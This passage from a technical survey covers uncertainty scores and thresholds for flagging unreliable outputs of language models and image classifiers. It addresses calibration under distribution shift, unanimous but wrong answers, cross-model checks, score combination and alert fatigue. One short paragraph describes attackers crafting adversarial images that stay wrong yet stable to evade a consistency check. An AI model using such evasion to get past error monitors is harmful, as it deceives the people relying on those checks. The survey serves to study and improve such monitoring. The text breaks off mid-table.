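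Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. The score measures the need for a hint, not uncertainty, but the threshold works the same way. Talukder and Haque recalibrated the threshold for each model, as Wienholt and colleagues did, and chose the value with the best F1, which was 0.60 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.24 for Gemma-3-1B. The false alarm rates were nearly identical, at 3.5% and 3.6%.

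Even a new prompt can make a threshold unsafe. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions, with a 10% limit on the accepted error rate, and then changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Threshold | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 87% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | original | 90% | 7.8% |
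| Step-by-step reasoning | original | 67% | 20.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | recalibrated | 36% | 6.7% |

With the reasoning prompt, the original threshold flagged 33% of answers instead of 13%, but the error rate among accepted answers nearly tripled. Someone watching only the flagged share might have thought the system had become more cautious.

### The lung-nodule thresholds

In *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024) added an uncertainty score to a program that estimates whether a spot on a lung scan is cancer. The program combines 20 neural networks, each of which estimates the risk of cancer. The score is the average entropy of the 20 estimates, in base 2, so it measures how uncertain the individual estimates are, not how much they differ. If ten networks put the risk at 1% and ten put it at 99%, the score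 would be only 0.08.

The researchers set thresholds at 0.51 and 0.59, the 90th and 95th percentiles of scores in a Danish screening trial. A nodule would score 0.51 if all the networks estimated its risk at about 11%, or all at about 89%. They then applied both thresholds to scans from a Dutch hospital.

| | Screening trial | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 883 | 374 |
| Malignant | 7% | 55% |
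| Flagged at 0.51 | 10% | 27% |
| Flagged at 0.59 | 5% | 15% |
| AUROC of accepted nodules at 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of flagged nodules at 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A hospital that planned for 100 reviews per 1,000 nodules would have needed 270. The label was still informative, because the program was much better at telling malignant from benign among the accepted nodules. (AUROC here is the chance that a random malignant nodule gets a higher cancer risk than a random benign one. It doesn't measure how well the uncertainty score finds errors.)

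The 0.51 threshold flagged 38% of malignant nodules and 8% of benign ones in the screening trial, but 23% of malignant nodules and 32% of benign ones at the hospital. Applied to the hospital's higher share of cancers, the trial's rates would flag 25% of all nodules. That is close to the actual 27% only by coincidence, so the higher share of cancers doesn't explain the extra flags.

The hospital's malignant nodules were larger (median 22 mm, compared with 11 mm) and probably easier to recognise. Its benign nodules were larger too, but size explains only part of the change, because the flagged share also rose among benign nodules smaller than 6 mm, from 2% to 12%. Peeters and colleagues also point to the hospital's more varied scanning methods.

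The accepted label did not guarantee good decisions. If doctors set the cut-off for calling a nodule malignant so that 95% of accepted benign nodules fall below it, the program detects 83% of accepted cancers in the screening trial but only 34% in the hospital (95% interval 17% to 54%). Removing the flagged nodules raised the hospital AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.90, which could be due to chance. The study doesn't report the program's error rate on accepted nodules.

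### A threshold that worked across hospitals

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) reported better results in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They trained a network to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma on microscope slides. The uncertainty score for each small piece of a slide was the spread of 30 repeated predictions, made the same way as in the radiotherapy study. They used only training data to choose thresholds with Youden's index, first for the pieces and then for whole slides.

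| New data | Accuracy without a threshold | Accuracy of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 416 patients from several institutions | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 100% |
| 700 squamous cancers from other organs | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 2,456 adenocarcinomas from other organs | 76.3% | 95.2% |

One of the two studies tested whether a percentile threshold flags the expected share of cases, while Dolezal and colleagues mainly measured accuracy among accepted cases. The share they flagged also changed, from an average of 18% in cross-validation on the original data to 34% for squamous cancers and 41% for adenocarcinomas from other organs. They advise measuring the share again for each new dataset.

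The slides from several institutions also differed less from the training slides than the hospital's nodules did from the screening trial's. Both sets of slides contained the two cancers in almost equal numbers, and the researchers had removed tumours that combine the two types.

The threshold worked less well on 4,015 slides of other tumours, for which neither of the model's two possible answers could be right. It flagged 78.5% of them and accepted 21.5%. Suppose such tumours made up 100 of every 1,000 slides, and the threshold accepted three quarters of the other 900, with an error rate of 2.5% among those accepted. The 697 accepted slides would then include about 22 slides of other tumours and 17 ordinary errors, raising the error rate among accepted slides from 2.5% to 5.5%.

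Results for text are also mixed. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and found that error rates on another stayed broadly close to the targets, especially the stricter ones. In *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification* (2024), Peluso, Danciu and colleagues met their accuracy targets on cancer reports from the same source as their training data, but said the results on reports from elsewhere were harder to interpret.

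### Nine shifted environments in SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested certified thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four familiar tasks, including sorting news stories and answering science questions. They used Learn then Test to certify thresholds at 90% confidence, with a target error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers.

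The tests covered nine changed environments. Three had new subject matter, two had different proportions of news topics, and one included requests that fitted none of the named options. The other three reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests for each rule. A test counted as a violation if more than 10% of accepted answers were wrong.

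| Model | Rule | Coverage | Accepted error rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Highest option probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| | Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| | Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Highest option probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| | Learned uncertainty score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| | Full SHIFT-JEV method | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

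The learned score accounts for the number of options, which may be why it did better than the highest probability. The full method adds more signals and a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but it did not clearly improve on the learned score.

The average error rates make the rules look safer than they are, because an environment where a rule accepts nothing counts as having no errors. The 27 tests are also not independent. Five of the full method's six violations on Qwen3-4B came from one training run. With a 5% limit, the full method had no violations, but it accepted at most 1.4% of the shifted inputs.

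In simulated streams of inputs, the learned score's threshold failed in two ways. On customer messages with 77 possible intents, it accepted no answers from either model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it accepted 66.5% of Qwen3-4B's answers, and 16.0% of those were wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option, the full method still accepted about 60% of answers, all of which were wrong.

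### When the better score depends on the mix of questions

A change in the mix of questions can also affect which uncertainty score is best. Suppose half the answers are wrong in both maths and trivia. Score A is 0.7 for wrong maths answers and 0.6 for correct ones, and 0.2 for wrong trivia answers and 0.1 for correct ones, so its AUROC is 1 on each subject. Score B uses the same scale for both subjects and has an AUROC of 0.80 on each.

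On an equal mix of the two subjects, A's AUROC falls to 0.75, while B's stays at 0.80. A quarter of the comparisons pair a wrong trivia answer with a correct maths answer, and A ranks all of these the wrong way round. If maths questions make up 90% of the mix, such pairs are 9% of comparisons, and A's AUROC is 0.91, again higher than B's. A single threshold has the same problem, because a threshold of 0.5 on score A flags every maths answer and no trivia answers.

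In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks. They compared 35 uncertainty methods in pairs. On the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs, but some mix of the tasks reversed the result in 66 of those pairs.

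Replacing each score with its rank within its task removed all 66 reversals. In the example, this would put A's maths and trivia scores on the same scale. The developer has to know which task each question belongs to, and ranking within tasks can discard useful information if one task has more errors than another.

The number of reversals also depends on how researchers define a correct answer. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 persisted in the second half under all three definitions. In a separate test on distorted images, 15 comparisons had the same winner for all four families of distortion, and none reversed under any mix of them.

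### Fresh calibration cases

The old guarantee does not apply to outputs from a new source, so the most direct remedy is to check those outputs and choose the threshold again. For example, the calibration from TriviaQA performed poorly on PopQA.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured how many fresh cases this takes. It moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, to the science questions in ARC Challenge. The table shows the model's coverage with a 10% limit on errors and 95% confidence.

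| Fresh checked cases | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Old and fresh cases combined | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

With only 25 cases from the new source, no threshold can pass, because even with zero errors the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3%. Adding old cases can lower this bound, but only by assuming that they represent the new source. With 100 or more new cases, including the old ones mostly lowers coverage.

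Saeed and colleagues had less success with 160 fresh cases per task, after also retraining the models. Qwen3-4B accepted 67% of customer requests in one task, with 3.5% errors. It accepted only 22 of 300 tweets about finance and got six of those wrong.

### Separate thresholds and simulated changes

Separate thresholds for known groups help when the mix of those groups changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* calibrated thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. A single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of 500 trials, while separate thresholds never exceeded it.

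The comparison was partly circular because the researchers defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold. When they defined difficulty by another model's score instead, the failure rates were 31% and 2%. The system still has to identify each question's group.

Giving each model its own threshold can't correct for behaviour that changes after calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set a separate threshold for each language model based on its answers in a first round. The threshold determined which answers remained possible, and the correct answer should have been among them 90% of the time. Once the models began conforming, that rate fell to about 72% for Llama.

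A developer can also test a threshold on deliberately changed data before using it. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds on the familiar task and on two stand-in tasks, science questions and emotion recognition, then applied the stricter threshold to every input. This reduced violations to three of 27 for Qwen3-0.6B and two of 27 for Qwen3-4B, but it also reduced coverage for the larger model from 60% to 53%. They noticed the advantage of using the stricter threshold only after seeing the results, so this rule needs testing on other changes to the data.

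### Monitoring without correct answers

Tracking the share of cases flagged requires no checked answers and can reveal some changes quickly. At the lung-nodule study's first threshold, 50 nodules should produce about five flags, but at the hospital's rate they would produce 13 or 14. If the true share were still 10%, a count of 13 or more would occur in only about one in 1,000 such batches. The hospital could have discovered the workload problem long before it had confirmed diagnoses.

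The share of flagged predictions can't show whether errors have increased. In the first table, it stays at 22% while the error rate among accepted predictions doubles. It can also rise because the inputs are unfamiliar, even if the model handles them well.

Saeed and colleagues tested other signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. One measured how far each input was from familiar data and raised an alarm when large distances accumulated. It detected at least 97% of changes in subject matter, typically within about 12 inputs, but almost never detected changes in the proportions of news topics. A test that compared the mix of predicted topics with the usual mix detected 95% of those changes for Qwen3-0.6B and 99% for Qwen3-4B, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively.

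These signals can raise an alarm when errors have not risen, as when the proportions of news topics changed but accuracy did not fall. They can also miss errors: when the researchers removed the correct option, every answer was wrong, but the distance measure classed none of the inputs as unfamiliar.

To detect a rise in errors, someone has to keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs. Suppose a developer checks 100 a week and investigates if at least 13 are wrong. If the error rate among accepted outputs stays at its original 7.7%, about 4% of weeks will trigger an investigation. If the rate doubles to 15.4%, each weekly sample has a 79% chance of triggering one.

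## Confident errors and how well the scores separate right from wrong

A confident error is a wrong output with a low uncertainty score. Suppose a language model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A developer asks it for the capital 15 times, and it answers "Sydney" every time. The entropy of the answers and the disagreement score are both 0, just as they would be for a question the model always gets right. No score is lower than 0, so a threshold low enough to flag this answer would flag every answer.

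The argument has four premises:

1. The score depends only on the sampled answers.
2. All the answers come from one model.
3. The model gets the same question every time and always gives the same wrong answer.
4. The system treats answers with equal scores alike.

If all four are true, a system that accepts unanimous right answers must also accept this wrong one. Sampling more answers helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

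A better signal has to make at least one premise false. It can use more than the answers, such as the model's reasons or token probabilities, add another model, or change the model's input. It can also account for the kind of question, since equal scores don't always carry equal risk. In the radiology study, for example, GPT-4.1 was wrong on most of the abnormality questions that passed the strict threshold.

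### How often unanimous answers are wrong

In the medical study *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues found that unanimous answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were often wrong on two question sets besides MedQA and MedXpertQA.

| Questions | First vote unanimous | Wrong among unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% (100 of 746) |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
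| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

A more capable model can agree with itself more without being right more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was this consistent on 62% of the questions, and its answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. Overall, the two models' majority answers were about equally accurate. The data came from 53 members of a university course who wrote their own prompts, but Ding found the same pattern in a small repeat with one fixed prompt.

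A 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to the thought experiment. They drew 15 answers per question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The second figure can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has an entropy of 0, so it can never score higher than a right answer. If 92% of the right answers also score 0, those ties count as half and the remaining comparisons count as zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.46.

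Training models to follow instructions and preferences seems to make their confident errors harder to detect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) drew ten new answers to questions that models had confidently answered wrong. In models trained this way, 68.4% of these errors came back with the same invented name. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the instruction-tuned ones.

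In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced errors in two Qwen3 models but made agreement between answers a poorer guide to the errors that remained. Althoubi ran each model with reasoning mode on and off and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, then 7 of the 15 possible pairs match, which is 0.47. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.60 to 0.75 for the smaller model on MMLU-Pro. It also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

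In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the agreement among a model's wrong answers could be explained by a stable preference for one wrong answer on each question. In five open models, this preference accounted for nearly all of the agreement. In GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

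A model can consistently prefer a wrong answer without having a false belief about the subject. *HACK* examined only false answers to questions for which the model demonstrably had the right answer, and the model gave 9% to 43% of them with high certainty. On multiple-choice questions, the model may favour a position in the list. According to Althoubi, shuffling the options in Ding's study lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. A developer can easily guard against this by changing the order for each sample, since a model that always picks option B will then give several different answers.

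### Reasons and counter-evidence

Wang and colleagues built ProbeGuard to find wrong answers among unanimous ones. It runs on top of a system that asks for eight answers with explanations, searches a medical library if they disagree, and votes again until the answers are unanimous or eight rounds have passed.

One ProbeGuard check compares the concluding sentences of the eight explanations. For each of the 28 pairs, a separate model estimates the probability that one conclusion implies the other, in both directions. ProbeGuard keeps the lower probability, so 0.9 and 0.6 count as 0.6, and then averages the pairs. The idea is that answers based on knowledge should cite the same mechanism, while answers based on a misconception need improvised reasons, which differ. The check may fail when a misconception comes with its own standard explanation.

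The other check tests the answer that won the vote. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against that answer, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times with the documents in view. Its instructions are to reconsider but keep its answer unless the evidence warrants a change. The score is the share of the eight new answers that match the original.

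On MedQA, the majority answer changed for 14.0% of the wrong unanimous votes and 4.2% of the right ones. The documents caused most of these changes. The challenge without documents changed no votes, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones.

A changed majority would be a weak trust label. It would flag 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 right ones, so a third of the flags would be correct. Removing the flagged answers would lower the error rate only from 13.4% to 12.2%. The share of answers kept has more levels than a yes-or-no flip and ranks the answers somewhat better.

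| Signal, on unanimous MedQA answers only | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement or entropy of the answers | 0.50 |
| Agreement of the reasons | 0.587 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.599 |
| P(True) | 0.602 |
| Share kept under counter-evidence | 0.642 |
| Token probabilities of the response | 0.680 |
| Reasons and counter-evidence | 0.685 |
| Reasons, counter-evidence and token probabilities | 0.730 |

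Token probabilities do nearly as well as ProbeGuard's two checks together and require almost no extra computation, if the developer can see them. The counter-evidence check takes a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the answers. Combining token probabilities with both checks gives the best result.

The study's reported gain in AUROC, from 0.512 to 0.696, covers all MedQA questions, not just the unanimous ones. The 0.512 is for agreement in the final vote. Since the system keeps voting until everyone agrees, that agreement is 100% for nearly every question and can't be used to rank the answers. The entropy of the first vote already has an AUROC of 0.681, and ProbeGuard's score, which combines 34 features of the voting, improves on that by 0.015. The score helps more on unanimous answers, where the entropy of the vote is useless.

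Wang and colleagues then used Learn then Test to set a threshold for the unanimous answers, with a 15% error limit and 95% confidence. On average, the threshold accepted 55% of these answers, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. Scaled to all 746 unanimous answers, that is about 413 accepted answers with 37 errors, and 333 flagged answers with 63 errors. The threshold therefore flags about 63% of the confident errors, but also about 42% of the right answers.

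A 15% limit is lenient here, because accepting every unanimous answer would give an error rate of 13.4%. But the developer could not have certified that choice with a calibration half of 373 answers, because even at a true error rate of 15%, there is about a one-in-five chance of seeing 50 or fewer errors. With 875 calibration questions, certified coverage rose to 89%, and a 10% limit became possible for the first time, at 22% coverage.

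On the expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. Even with a perfect score, keeping errors to 15% of accepted answers would require flagging at least (0.79 − 0.15)/0.85, or 75%, of the unanimous answers. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for free-text answers and stronger models.

### Small changes to an image

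The image-classifier equivalent of giving a language model counter-evidence is to alter the picture slightly and see whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this in 201 evaluations. They made six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and the stability of the top class's probability. They compared it with plain confidence, the highest class probability for the unaltered image.

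A short calculation explains why the two scores overlap. Suppose the raw score of the predicted class is 5.0 and that of the runner-up is 3.0, a gap of 2.0. The prediction flips only if the change closes the gap, for example by lowering the top score by 1.0 and raising the other by 1.0. Write Δ for the list of changes in all the class scores and ‖Δ‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Whenever a prediction flips,

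gap ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

In the example, ‖Δ‖ is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and √2 times that is exactly 2.0. A smaller movement can't flip this prediction.

A flip therefore depends on the gap, which is already in the classifier's ordinary output, and on how far the scores move. Consistency can add information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. Kalita and Singh grouped images by gap and tested whether the size of the movement distinguished right predictions from wrong ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing.

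Plain confidence was accordingly the better score on clean images in every family of models.

| Models | Plain confidence, AUROC | Consistency, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 13 mixed architectures | 0.865 | 0.778 |

A frozen network has already been trained on other images, and the developer trains only a final layer. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and consistency took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

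Consistency did no better on confident errors. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of changes that kept the class had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the gap between the top two scores. However, each run had only about 15 such errors.

A developer who wants to know which predictions are stable can often use the gap alone. Kalita and Singh measured how far scores moved on one set of images and used the results to choose a minimum gap, with at most a 5% chance that an image would pass and its prediction would then flip. The rule passed 23% of new images without altering any of them. Of the images that passed, 98.9% had the right class, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

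Averaging the class probabilities over altered copies works better than counting flips. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Averaging gives a less noisy estimate of the probabilities, while a flip count discards most of each extra run's output.

The results change when something distorts the confidence itself. Noise made the CIFAR-10 networks overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. On the noisy images, a score based only on blurring reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise.

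Adversarial changes have a similar effect. At the smallest attack strength, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for plain confidence, because the attack made the wrong class look very likely. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can aim for predictions that are both wrong and stable. At twice the attack strength, this approach lowered the AUROC of consistency to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the prediction also fell, from 98% to 6%.

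On retinal scans, many errors were stable. The frozen convolutional networks were right on only 62% to 65% of the scans, but on average more than 90% of their predictions stayed the same after each change. One cause was that the diseases were not equally common in the training and test images. Drusen, deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training images and 25% of the test images, and one network recognised only 12% of them. Correcting the class probabilities for the new proportions raised drusen detection across the models from 14% to 53%. This closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency, so other causes remain. Correcting the predictions was the better remedy here because the wrong ones were as stable as the right ones.

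The smallest change that flips a prediction can be more informative than the response to six fixed changes, because it also reflects how sensitive the network is near that image. Yan and Weng found that it did better than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 in a network they had trained to bring wrong predictions closer to the decision boundary, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.937. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it did worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.847 against 0.868.

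### A second model

A second model may not make the same mistake as the first, so comparing the two can reveal confident errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives the first model's answer to another model and measures how improbable the words are under that second model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the answers of several models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty from the original model, the wrong ones showed more disagreement between models than the right ones. The paper argues against the common design of consulting other models only when the first is uncertain, because that design never checks confident errors.

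The gain from adding a second model depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 100 were wrong. If a second model were wrong on half of those 100 questions and on 10% of the other 646, then at the audit's rate it would repeat 30 of the errors and disagree with the other 70. It would also disagree with about 65 right answers. Flagging every disagreement would lower the error rate among accepted answers from 13.4% to 4.9%, and about half the flagged answers would be wrong. If the second model instead repeated 90 of the 100 errors, the error rate would still be 13.4%.

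Models from different companies can also share errors. In a small comparison, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

Another approach trains a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Gharoun and colleagues argue that no threshold on uncertainty can reliably catch confident errors in their COVID-19 classifier. Their second network receives the X-ray and the first network's entropy. It learns to output "trustworthy" only when the first network was right and its entropy was below a limit, so two images with the same entropy can get different labels. The second network needs examples of confident errors to learn this, but it may see few of them, because both networks are trained on the same data and a network usually makes few mistakes on images it has already learned from.

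### When combining scores helps

The simplest way to use several signals is to merge them into one score. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tried this with an image classifier that was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images. One signal was the entropy of the class probabilities. Another was feature distance, which measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from the average for its predicted class. A third score combined entropy, plain confidence and distance, using weights fitted by logistic regression. The table gives the number of errors among the images that each score ranked as most trustworthy.

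| Images accepted | Entropy | Feature distance | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

Distance selects images better than chance, since accepting 5,000 images at random would let through about 354 errors. But adding distance to entropy and confidence quadrupled the errors among the 5,000 most trusted images. Among the 9,000 most trusted, the increase almost disappeared.

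Gogulapati suggested an explanation for this pattern but did not test it. Among very confident predictions, entropies differ by tiny amounts, and even a modest distance can outweigh those differences. Suppose the combined score is entropy plus 0.4 times distance. A right prediction with an entropy of 0.01 and a distance of 1.5 scores 0.61, while a wrong one with an entropy of 0.05 and a distance of 0.5 scores 0.25. The combined score therefore ranks the right prediction as more uncertain, although entropy alone ranks the two correctly.

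The weaker ranking also made a threshold harder to certify. With a 5% error limit and 250 checked images, only entropy yielded a certified threshold, which accepted 71% of new images. Distance and the combination yielded none. With 1,000 checked images, the threshold for entropy accepted 85% of new images, the one for the combination 81% and the one for distance 62%. The study covers one training run and clean images. It also uses a simple measure of distance, and a better one might perform better.

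Whether combining scores helps depends on how good each score is and how much they overlap. The table shows the effect of adding two scores with equal weight, assuming both follow bell curves with the same spread.

| AUROC of one score | AUROC of the other | Correlation | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 |

The correlation is measured within a group of outputs that are all right or all wrong. Combining two good scores helps a lot if they are unrelated, but hardly at all if they are near-copies. Gogulapati found almost no gain from combining entropy with plain confidence, which together had an AUROC of 0.9235, compared with 0.9233 for entropy alone. Adding a weak score lowers the result unless it gets a small weight, and even the best weight only brings the last row back to 0.80.

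*Knowing When to Answer* (2026) proves a related condition for combining two confidence estimates, which depends on how much their errors overlap. Some weighted average has a lower average squared error than either estimate only if the average product of their errors is smaller than both of their average squared errors. If the average squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09 and the average product is 0.02, the best weighted average has an average squared error of 0.036. If the average product is 0.05, the developer should use the better estimate alone.

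*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) scores how much a model's answer depends on the image by blurring part or all of it. On one test, this score had almost no correlation with the models' stated confidence (between −0.08 and 0.05). The sum of the two blurring scores was the best signal in only 3 of 18 tests, but its worst AUROC was higher than that of any other signal tested, so it is a reasonable default when the best signal is unknown. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, the paper's method of combining a language model's evidence about 200 legal cases reduced errors among the accepted cases by 35% at the strictest setting, compared with 17% for a plain average of the same evidence.

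Equal weighting did worse in two other papers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that it pulled a strong signal towards weaker ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* averaged a model's stated confidence with the support from three extra answers and found no reliable gain. Support was the weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet. All three extra answers repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

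Fitted weights can avoid that problem, but they may not suit new data, because a signal's value depends on the task. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), which tested a language model that runs on Apple devices, response length had an AUROC of 0.51 on factual questions and 0.68 on reasoning problems. A signal's relationship to correctness can even reverse. For one Qwen3 model, Althoubi found that a high probability for the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. In the medical study, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.40 on all MedQA questions and 0.68 on the unanimous ones, so a weight fitted on either group would have the wrong sign for the other.

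Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one set of mathematics problems, but it brought no gain on other subjects. Kalita and Singh found a similar result with noisy images. Adding consistency to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they fitted the weights on labelled images with the same kind of noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted them on clean images.

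## False alarms and how people act on labels

Trust labels help only if people respond to them sensibly, however well the underlying score separates right outputs from wrong ones. False alarms make this harder. When a system flags a correct output, someone may put off other work to check it, and a cautious user may discard it. Users may then take the next flag less seriously.

The rule in the first example flags 220 of 1,000 answers, including 80 correct ones. If each check takes three minutes, reviewers spend four hours on these false alarms. A single reviewer needs 11 hours to check all 220, so some correct answers arrive a working day late. If the system withholds flagged answers and nobody checks them, users lose 80 correct answers, a tenth of all the correct ones.

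Flagging more answers can let more errors through if the extra work makes the reviewer less attentive. Suppose the flagged answers contain 140 errors and the reviewer finds 90% of them, or 126. The developer then lowers the threshold to flag the riskiest of the accepted answers too, which adds 80 flags and 20 errors. If the heavier workload reduces the reviewer's success rate to 75%, they find only 120 of the 160 flagged errors. The detection rate has gone up, but six more errors get through. The earlier cost formula includes the share of errors a checker catches, but that share may depend on the threshold.

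### Alert fatigue

Hospitals call this loss of attention alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Fewer alerts would help in both cases, but if repetition is the cause, a hospital could start by cutting the alerts that recur most often.

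*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system. At one large academic hospital, a new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

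Clinicians can override most alerts without being tired of them. At that hospital, only about four of the 48 alerts mattered, so a clinician who overrode the other 44 would have been right to do so. To detect fatigue, a hospital has to measure how often clinicians override the alerts that do matter.

Designers often accept many false alarms by setting alarm thresholds very low, so that the system doesn't miss anything critical. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach". Operators who get frequent false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

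### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alarm, from reliance, which means not checking when there is no alarm. With trust labels, a user complies by checking an answer marked "check" and relies by using an answer marked "trusted" without checking it.

False alarms plausibly reduce compliance, and missed problems plausibly reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether these two effects are separate. Thirty-two students had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge, and press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials.

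One group of students had no help, and the other three groups each had an aid that gave a spoken warning. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Each faulty aid was therefore right in 48 of 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Response time to a failure the aid announced | Discrimination (d′) |
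|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no announcement) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
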